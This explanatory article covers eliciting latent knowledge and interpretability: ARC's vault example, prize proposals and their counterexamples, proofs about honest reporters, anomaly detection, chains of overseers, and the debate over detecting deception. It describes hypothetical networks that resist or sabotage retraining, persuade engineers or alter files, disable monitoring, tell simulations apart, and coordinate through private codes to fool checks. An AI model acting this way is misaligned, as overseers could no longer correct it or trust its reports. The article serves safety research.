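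The researchers thought penalising computing time was more promising, because the direct translator can reuse the predictor's calculations. They also considered rewarding reporters for using only the earlier stages of those calculations. Normally, the predictor must work out that a thief has taken the diamond before it can work out what the camera will show afterwards. But suppose the thief tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can ever notice. The predictor could then work out what people will believe before it works out whether the diamond is gone, and this reward would favour the wrong reporter.

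In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and Xu worked, invited other ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 for 56 of them, according to its *ELK prize results*. One proposal imagines a thief who puts up a screen showing a film of the untouched room, getting it up a little faster on each attempt. Once the thief is fast enough to put the screen up between two frames of the video, the human simulator's answer suddenly changes from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing else has changed. Training could penalise such jumps, but it is hard to measure how much has changed. If the predictor describes the world in something like sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its activations only slightly but greatly changes what they mean, so an honest reporter's answers would also jump suddenly.

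Another proposal is to alter the predictor's activations until the reporter changes one answer, rerun the rest of the calculation, and ask people whether the reporter's other answers now make sense. In the counterexample, the reporter decodes from the altered activations which answer the researchers are changing, then outputs what a person would expect to follow from that change. The test can fail this way only because its result comes from the reporter, whereas the result of the Texas swap came from the network under study.

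Some entrants proposed rewarding a reporter for answers that help a second AI, but the two could then develop a private code, as some jointly trained explainers did.

### Later work on the problem

Friedl and colleagues proved that training methods can't guarantee an honest reporter if they score networks only by their answers and have no preference among those that answer perfectly in training. If the person grading the answers is right throughout training but would make mistakes outside it, such a method may produce a network that predicts the grader's verdict instead of reporting its own best guess. In their example, an engineer correctly labels every piece of code in the training data but would miss subtler bugs. If the grader makes mistakes in training, and the network can learn their pattern, every network that performs optimally will copy those mistakes.

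This result shows that these methods may fail, not that they will. It doesn't prove that eliciting latent knowledge is impossible, despite the paper's title. Real training favours some networks over others that perform equally well, but nobody knows whether it favours honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, under suitable conditions, a sufficiently capable network with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Rewarding true answers is therefore a reasonable start wherever people can recognise them.

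The proof also does not rule out methods that look inside the network, and the paper suggests using interpretability to provide feedback during training. But if a more capable AI does the interpreting, people need a way to check its reports before they train on them.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines a method that may not need a full translation. Researchers would first find the normal reason the diamond appears on camera, using examples without tampering. For each new prediction, they would test whether that reason still applies. If it doesn't, they could treat the prediction as suspicious without understanding what replaced the normal reason.

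This could help with a network whose motives change after training, because its good behaviour would then have a different cause. It would help less with a network that had behaved well all along only to avoid retraining. That motive would already be the normal cause of its good behaviour, so nothing would look unusual until the behaviour itself changed.

### When the true account uses ideas that people lack

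An honest translation may not be possible if the network's concepts don't correspond to human ones. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch. A network might represent atoms where people think of solid objects, or predict society without using any individual's beliefs. The researchers worry most about messier mismatches, where people could not describe the network's concepts as either more or less detailed versions of their own.

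For example, eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning wood releases a substance called phlogiston. If one of them asked a modern chemist how much phlogiston a log releases, no number would be a true answer, and "none" would be misleading without an explanation of oxygen. Friedl and colleagues set this difficulty aside by assuming that the network and its developers divide the world into the same variables. They ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own picture of the world.

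A familiar word can fit a network's goal well enough to hide how the two differ. A network might have a goal that people would call helpfulness in every situation they have seen, but that would lead to very different behavior in situations they haven't. "It wants to help" would be the closest human description and would pass many tests. An explainer trained to satisfy its readers would probably choose that description over an accurate one that sounded strange.

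People can sometimes learn a new concept, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's. Christiano and colleagues compare the task to receiving the computer code that runs our universe. People might need tens of thousands of years to discover its rules from scratch, but with the code, they might need only a few years to see how it corresponds to the world they know. The right correspondence might "click into place". The researchers don't consider this hope sufficient, because they can't yet say how anyone would confirm that the correspondence was right.

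A more modest solution is to ask about consequences that people already understand. In the vault example, people can reject a plan without knowing how the tampering works if they get an honest "no" when they ask whether the camera shows the real room. They could also ask whether a network would disable its monitoring if it had the chance, without knowing what goal this would serve. An honest answer would be enough for many decisions, but people would still need a way to tell whether it was honest.

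### Turning a claim about goals into a prediction

A claim about what a network wants is easier to test than the vault story might suggest, because it implies predictions about the network itself. Suppose an explainer claims that a network wants to avoid retraining and identifies the activations that represent this goal. If the claim is right, strengthening those activations should make the network accept a worse result on its task to avoid retraining. The network should also switch methods when the situation changes, for instance by persuading an engineer in one case and altering a file in another. Its behavior on tasks unrelated to retraining should be mostly unaffected.

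As with the Texas features, checkers should also test the closest alternative explanation. If the activations represented any interruption of the network's work, strengthening them should also make the network resist pausing while its users have lunch. The checkers should choose the situation after the explainer has committed to its claim, so that the explainer can't fit the claim to the test. The explainer could help by pointing out where the two explanations differ most, but if it were dishonest, it would steer checkers towards tests that both would pass. A second AI could earn a reward for finding a better test, as a critic does in debate.

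Experiments are better at showing that a network has a dangerous goal than at showing that it has none. If a network repeatedly sabotages its retraining, and changing a few activations stops the sabotage without affecting anything else, people have good reason to act even if they can't describe the goal exactly. To show that no such goal exists, they would also have to rule out its appearing in situations they haven't thought of.

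Some of the most important predictions are too dangerous to test directly, such as what a network would do with control of a real power grid. A simulation is safer, but if the network recognises that it is in one, the result shows only how it behaves in simulations.

### Comparing several explainers

Checkers could ask several explainers the same question. Suppose each of two explainers is wrong 10% of the time on yes-or-no questions about a network. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time and both are wrong 1% of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 1.2% of the time. But if half of each explainer's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as similar training data, that figure rises to about 6%.

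The Alignment Research Center rejects agreement among reporters as a complete solution to its problem. If training tends to produce human simulators, several reporters will agree because they all predict the same human mistake. Agreement helps only if some of the reporters are already honest.

Disagreement among explainers may be more useful than agreement. Checkers could train a varied group of explainers and investigate whenever any of them reports a problem. One honest explainer would then be enough to raise the alarm, as long as the others don't raise so many false alarms that checkers start ignoring them. The method fails if training rewards explainers for sounding alarming or for being different. Checkers also need a way to investigate an alarm, which again means testing the network.

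### A chain of slightly stronger checkers

People might also build trust through a chain of overseers, like the one Engels and colleagues modelled, that starts with people and ends with the explainer. No checker in the chain would have to judge something far beyond its ability.

Errors can accumulate across the steps. If each of 20 steps has an independent 2% chance of letting through an untrustworthy checker, and nobody catches the mistake later, the chance that all 20 steps are sound is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Raising that to 95% would require a failure rate of at most about 0.26% per step. The real chance could be higher, because later checkers might catch earlier mistakes, or lower, because an untrustworthy checker might approve another on purpose. People can measure the error rate of the first few steps against answers they know, but they won't know the answers for the last few.

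Some prize entrants suggested a similar chain for training reporters. They would start with a predictor so simple that direct translation is the easiest way to answer questions, then improve the predictor and its reporter in small steps. At each step, adjusting an honest reporter should be easier than replacing it with a human simulator. Many machine learning researchers similarly hope that if a system is trained to be honest early on, small updates will be enough to keep it honest.

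The Alignment Research Center objects that a predictor can acquire an entirely new method without any sudden change in its predictions. Its example is the Game of Life, a simulation in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to fixed rules. One can predict it square by square, or by following gliders, which are patterns that travel across the grid. A predictor that works square by square could give a little weight to a second method based on gliders, then gradually rely on it more. The honest reporter would need a complete translation of the new method from the start. If that was harder than simulating a person, training might produce a reporter that was honest about what the predictor worked out from squares but not from gliders.

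Training on a series of better human judgements has a comparable weakness. Researchers could train a reporter on the conclusions people reach after investigating for a day, then a week, then a year, and hope that it learns to report the truth directly. It might instead learn to imitate someone with ten years to investigate, who could still miss a sufficiently clever theft.

### How reliable could interpretability become?

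In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that we need to look inside networks because their behaviour is a poor guide to whether they are deceptive. He compares questioning a model to asking people whether they are terrorists, which can be informative but shouldn't be relied on. He wants a tool like an MRI scan that would be highly likely to find tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other faults. Developers could scan a model, train it to correct any problems, and scan it again.

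In 2025 Amodei said he would bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also worried that the work might come too late, because he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's NLAs have since been useful in audits, but people can't yet accept their results without other evidence.

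Other researchers think interpretability is worth pursuing but doubt that it will reliably find deception in systems far more capable than people. They object that Amodei's argument holds behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. A deceptive network can fake its behaviour, but researchers can also misread its activations, miss part of what it represents, or have no way to measure how much they have understood. A network also seems to contain many rare special cases and half-learned habits alongside its cleaner mechanisms, so someone who had explained 99% of it would still have to ask whether the deception was in the remaining 1%. A capable enough network might also learn to calculate in ways that the available tools can't interpret.

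These researchers recommend combining imperfect methods. Developers could use internal detectors that need little compute to choose which conversations to examine more closely, ask many copies of a model the same question while preventing them from coordinating, and use interventions to make a model less likely to suspect a test. If a behavioural test and an internal one each miss 30% of deceptive networks, together they miss 9% if their failures are independent, but 30% if both miss the same networks. Even a 9% miss rate would fall far short of the reliability people might want before trusting a system that could cause a catastrophe, such as a 99.9% chance of preventing one.

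Work on latent knowledge supports both views. Friedl and colleagues' proof supports Amodei's case for looking inside, because it shows that feedback on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. The vault counterexamples support the doubts about what looking inside can achieve, because the reporter has full access to the predictor's activations and can still learn to say what people would believe. The disagreement is partly about what future research will find, and the sceptics themselves are unsure what thousands of AI researchers working on interpretability might discover.
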